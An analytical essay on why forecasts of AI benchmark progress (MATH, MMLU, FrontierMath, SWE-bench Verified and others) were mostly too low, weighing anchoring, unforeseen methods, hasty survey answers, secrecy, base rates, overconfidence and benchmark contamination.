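The SWE-bench error is for all respondents, most of whom answered after o3 was announced. In all four cases, the forecast was wrong in the same direction as the starting figure. The respondents' explanations suggest why. According to Epoch AI, many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and some who gave lower SWE-bench forecasts had reasoned from 55%, the figure shown before the organisers updated it.

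This does not establish anchoring, because a forecaster who reasons sensibly from a wrong number will make the same mistake. To test for anchoring, organisers would have to hide the correct current score from a random half of the forecasters, and nobody appears to have done this. Wrong starting figures explain only part of the error in the revenue forecasts.

### Methods nobody had counted

A forecaster can list the known ways to raise a score and add up the likely gains. This kind of forecast should be accurate while developers extend known methods, but far too low when a new method arrives.

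The underestimates mostly coincided with the arrival of new methods. When Hypermind's crowd made its first forecasts, nobody had tried step-by-step reasoning or voting on MATH, and Minerva used both. In December 2024, o3 passed the FrontierMath score that early respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Reasoning models also made the 2023 survey's dates for mathematics look far too late. In 2023, between these advances, the records came mostly from a larger and better-trained model, and Steinhardt's itemised forecast was close.

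When Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, they warned that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that, if that continued, researchers would need better algorithms as well as larger models. They were right, but a forecaster who believed them still couldn't tell whether researchers would find those algorithms in one year or ten.

Low medians can be reasonable in this situation. Suppose that every year there is a 20% chance that a new method raises a score by 40 points, and that otherwise the score rises by 5. A forecaster who knows this should give a median gain of 5 points every year. Over five years she will typically be exactly right four times and 35 points too low once, so her forecasts will be 7 points too low on average. Her medians are still correct, but a 90% range that stopped at 15 points would be a mistake, because it would leave out the 20% chance of a 40-point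 gain.

Hypermind's forecasters were overconfident about the MATH benchmark in 2021. Given what they knew, it was defensible to expect a score of 12.7%, but not to treat 50% as almost impossible.

Forecasters can sometimes measure the room for improvement before anyone knows how to use it. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt pointed out that a smaller version of Minerva solved at least 68% of the MATH problems with correct reasoning at least once in 256 attempts. Its first answer was right about 28% of the time, and voting raised this to about 43%. A reliable way to pick out the correct attempt could therefore add another 25 points.

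He also noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps adjust upwards. His final median for MATH was 3.4 points too high. Allowing for unknown methods will often look unnecessary in a year when no new ones appear.

Unknown methods can't explain the errors on the language milestones in the 2022 survey. OpenAI had described the main training method behind ChatGPT in March 2022, three months before the survey opened, but respondents still put the tasks that ChatGPT soon achieved four to ten years away. Unknown methods don't explain the error in Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 either, since Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would beat it.

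### Quick answers and paid ones

Researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys had a few minutes for each question and nothing to gain from being right. Alexander thinks many of them made up an opinion on the spot. He compares them with respondents to a 2010 poll, more of whom supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. The 2016 survey has a similar inconsistency. Researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to sort unfamiliar images answered 2020, but those who were asked how likely this was by 2026 also answered 50%.

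Hasty answers should be erratic, but they would also be too cautious if people who haven't thought about a question tend to choose a modest number. The end-of-2024 survey contains a hint of this. Respondents who forecast less than 0.9 on RE-Bench gave little reasoning, and Epoch AI quotes the remark "this was a naive guess" as typical. Those who forecast 1.2 or more gave arguments, for example that developers would work hard on such tasks and get quick feedback. But few respondents explained their answers.

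If lack of effort causes the bias, paying forecasters should reduce it, but the evidence that it does is weak. Prieto presumed that the prizes in the Metaculus tournament had made forecasters more careful, yet the crowd still underestimated benchmark scores. Steinhardt came to think that Hypermind's forecasters were either not very good at AI questions or not trying hard enough, but Minerva also surprised the well-paid Samotsvety group. Steinhardt's own research group spent an hour on its forecasts in an ordinary meeting and did about as well as anyone.

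How forecasters spent their time probably mattered more than whether anybody paid them. Barnett had money at stake in his bet against short timelines, but did not look closely at the MATH problems until after he had made it. Steinhardt's group read the Minerva paper and sorted the model's mistakes by type. But nobody has randomly paid some AI forecasters and not others, so the effect of money is uncertain.

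### Results that laboratories had not published

Some forecasters were predicting the performance of models that already existed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Hypermind's second round closed on 14 August, and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament could revise their forecasts until 31 October. During the tournament's last two months, a few people could therefore have known of a model that would raise the MMLU record by 19 points. One participant did know and withdrew from the question, while the others had to base their forecasts on Chinchilla's record of 67.5%.

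Secrecy was probably not the main cause, because it would have made outsiders in general miss the 2023 result. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd came within five points of it in July 2022, before OpenAI had finished training the model.

Secrecy can also cause only limited errors. GPT-4 stayed private for about seven months, so a forecaster who knew only what was public was about seven months behind. That delay is a serious handicap in a one-year forecast, but it hardly matters for the researchers who predicted in 2023 that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in 2050, since no laboratory had an unpublished proof.

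FrontierMath best supports this explanation. OpenAI announced o3's score six weeks after Tao and Gowers had described the problems as far beyond existing systems, and three weeks after AI Digest opened its survey. OpenAI must have been developing the model while some of these forecasters were making their predictions. Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Amodei had it when he wrongly forecast that AI would soon write 90% of all code.

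### Which past to extrapolate

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. A simple version is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next trial as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule gives an AI that has lost a yearly contest eight times in a row a 1 in 10 chance of winning the ninth, whether it came last every year or has just missed first place.

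Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus with this rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus's score was better than the rule's by 1.25 on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Its forecasters improved on a mechanical base rate even for AI, though by about 30% less than usual, perhaps only because the AI questions were harder.

The 2022 tournament is better evidence. If superforecasters assumed slow change everywhere, they should have done worse than specialists where change was fast and better where it was slow. They did worse on AI and better on green hydrogen and carbon capture. But the same pattern would appear if specialists expected rapid progress in whatever they study.

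Base rates could have worked well for MMLU. Steinhardt calculated three past rates of improvement from the scores of models without special training for the exam. The table extends each rate from Chinchilla's record in March 2022.

| Rate taken from | Points a month | Score implied for June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2022 | 2.5 | 105% (impossible) |
| July 2020 to December 2021 | 0.95 | 82% |
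| October 2020 to December 2021 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Steinhardt's rough overall rate | 1.2 | 85.5% |
| Hypermind's forecast | 0.33 | 72.5% |
| Actual result | 1.26 | 86.4% |

Steinhardt would have come within a point of the result if he had extended his overall rate. He assumed that progress would slow down and forecast 82%. Hypermind's forecast implied that progress would fall to less than half the slowest rate Steinhardt had measured. Even counted from mid-July, it implied a gain of less than half a point a month. Hypermind's forecasters would have done better by relying *more* on a base rate, if they had taken it from the benchmark's recent history rather than from decades of disappointed hopes for AI.

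Sarma and colleagues write that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more for predicting general AI. For predicting benchmarks one or two years ahead, there is now slight evidence that knowledge of AI matters more.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow, so more results fall outside them, both above and below. The errors run mostly in one direction only if surprises do too, as happens when new methods occasionally cause large jumps and a record can never fall. Forecasters' narrow ranges and the methods they didn't foresee together explain the errors in the early benchmark contests better than either does alone.

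Near the top of a scale, making a forecast range slightly wider can greatly reduce the risk of a surprise. Steinhardt's forecast for the MATH record in June 2024 had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Using the Metaculus crowd's forecast from August 2023, Steinhardt calculated a 7% chance that the record would pass his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would pass theirs. He credits the difference to his practice at calibration. The record stayed below both 95th percentiles, so the outcome can't confirm that his was better.

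Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) that many people he spoke to were very confident about where AI was heading. He thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier and would have been wrong.

In the end-of-2024 survey, 81% of forecasters' 80% ranges for benchmarks contained the result, compared with 73% for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's main problem and only 58% for revenue. The median forecast was too high for public concern and too low for revenue, so ranges that were too narrow missed in both directions. The same people were well calibrated on benchmarks but overconfident on the other two questions, which suggests that overconfidence depends partly on how much data forecasters have.

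### Did only the scores improve?

Even if all these results are right, the forecasters may have correctly judged what AI would be able to do. Scores may have risen faster than they predicted because companies trained models for the tests and because test questions leaked into the training data. Sarma and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

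There is good evidence that benchmark questions leaked into training data, a problem known as contamination. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4, given MMLU questions with one answer option removed, correctly filled in the missing option 57% of the time. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task in at least some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to solve tasks that had been in their training data.

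Companies have influenced tests in other ways. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one Meta released. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's own tests gave o3 a lower score than OpenAI had reported, but still about nine times the earlier record. But those tests used the same problems, so they can't rule out that OpenAI's access helped.

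How much contamination would it take to rescue Hypermind's MMLU forecast? Suppose that GPT-4 had memorised the answers to a share *m* of the exam and got 72.5% of the rest right, as the crowd expected. Its score would be

*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.725 = 0.864

which gives *m* = 0.51. GPT-4 would have had to memorise about half of the exam. The 57% figure means that we can't dismiss this, although a model can recognise a question's options without knowing which is correct. GPT-4 also got an A on a new exam by Caplan, whose earlier one had answers online. Contamination may explain part of the MMLU gain, but probably not all of it.

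Leaks and targeting do not seem to have been the main reason for the errors. If they had been, scores should have exceeded forecasts most where these problems were worst. SWE-bench Verified has the best-documented contamination of the five benchmarks in the end-of-2024 survey, and it is the only one on which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents had also expected companies to tune their models for it, and pointed out that Anthropic often put it first in its announcements. The Cybench result was 20 points above the forecast, even though many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it.

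New problems test ability more directly. Models did very well on the 2025 Olympiad problems, which contestants and AI systems first saw in the same month, and on the December 2025 Putnam problems, which were equally new. Open problems are a better test still, because there is no solution to memorise. AI agents settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions in the summer of 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed that November. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were forecasting achievements of this kind, not test scores. Their dates were far too late, so they underestimated how quickly AI's mathematical ability would improve.

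The sceptic has a stronger case outside mathematics. Forecasters expected AI to be a large help to experienced programmers in METR's first trial and to novices in the laboratory, but the programmers took longer with AI and the novices did no better with language models. Patel, the podcaster, has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support him, except that AI companies' revenue grew faster than even its enthusiastic respondents had expected. Customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful.

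Targeting a benchmark can also produce real progress. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to meet. If forecasters assume that researchers will work no harder on a benchmark after it becomes famous, they will underestimate progress, even if every later gain is genuine.

### Where forecasters expected too much

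Grey and Segerie write that forecasts "consistently underestimate near-term progress". There are clear exceptions, and their causes differ.

The Hypermind crowd overestimated progress on recognising altered photographs in 2022. No method comparable to Minerva's appeared for that benchmark, and companies had less commercial reason to work on it than on language models. The error was only four points, so it may need no further explanation.

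Robots are a better example, since the 2016 panel had expected them to fold laundry by about 2021. A language model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in an hour while a program marks the answers, but a robot has to handle a real shirt that somebody must crumple again before the next attempt. Running is easier to practise in a computer simulation than handling cloth, which may be why robots met the running milestone early. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to construct such explanations after seeing the results.

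The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high partly because of flaws in the test itself. Respondents reasoned that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve and flatten near the ceiling, which many put at about 90%. But in 35.5% of the problems OpenAI audited, the tests required specific details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for instance, requires a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

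Leaked solutions raised scores, which may be how models together solved 87% of the problems when only about 84% were fair. On one nearly impossible problem, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included details from the release notes of a later version of the software. Because faults and leaks moved scores in opposite directions, the 7-point error is weak evidence that respondents overestimated the models' ability to program.

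People who expected very fast progress have also overshot. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The usual explanations for why forecasters were too cautious don't apply here. These forecasters had allowed for methods that did not yet exist and for AI that would speed up its own development, but they somewhat overestimated the effect.

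### Learning, or different people?

Forecasts made at the end of 2024 were more accurate than earlier ones partly because of their timing. Reasoning models had just appeared, and developers spent 2025 improving them, so forecasters didn't need to foresee another change of that size. Respondents who answered before o3's announcement had nearly the same deadline as those who answered after it, and came from the same newsletter and social media audience. The early group's FrontierMath forecasts were far too low, while the later group's were somewhat too high. News of the method probably explains most of that difference.

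The pool of forecasters changed between surveys, so a change in the median forecast doesn't by itself show that forecasters learned from their earlier mistakes. Suppose that 30 out of 100 forecasters expect a score of 80% and the other 70 expect 50%. The median is 50%. If the organisers recruit through an AI newsletter the next year and get 70 of the first kind and 30 of the second, the median rises to 80% even though nobody has changed their mind. A similar shift surely happened between the researcher surveys and AI Digest's survey, where half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030.

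Showing that forecasters learned requires following the same people over time. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament raised their upper limit for MATH from 55% to about 90% within four months, after Minerva's result. Steinhardt at first doubted the crowd's forecasts as too bold, then later made good ones himself. Both had learned an important fact about what models could do, which is different from getting better at anticipating the next surprise. Hypermind's crowd was 10 points too low on MMLU in the first round and 14 points too low in the second, though its membership may have changed.

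In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it will question the same panel of experts repeatedly, which should make the two easier to tell apart. Cotra's forecasts are a small example. She overestimated most benchmarks for 2025, but by March 2026 her new forecast of the programming tasks AI could complete was already too low.
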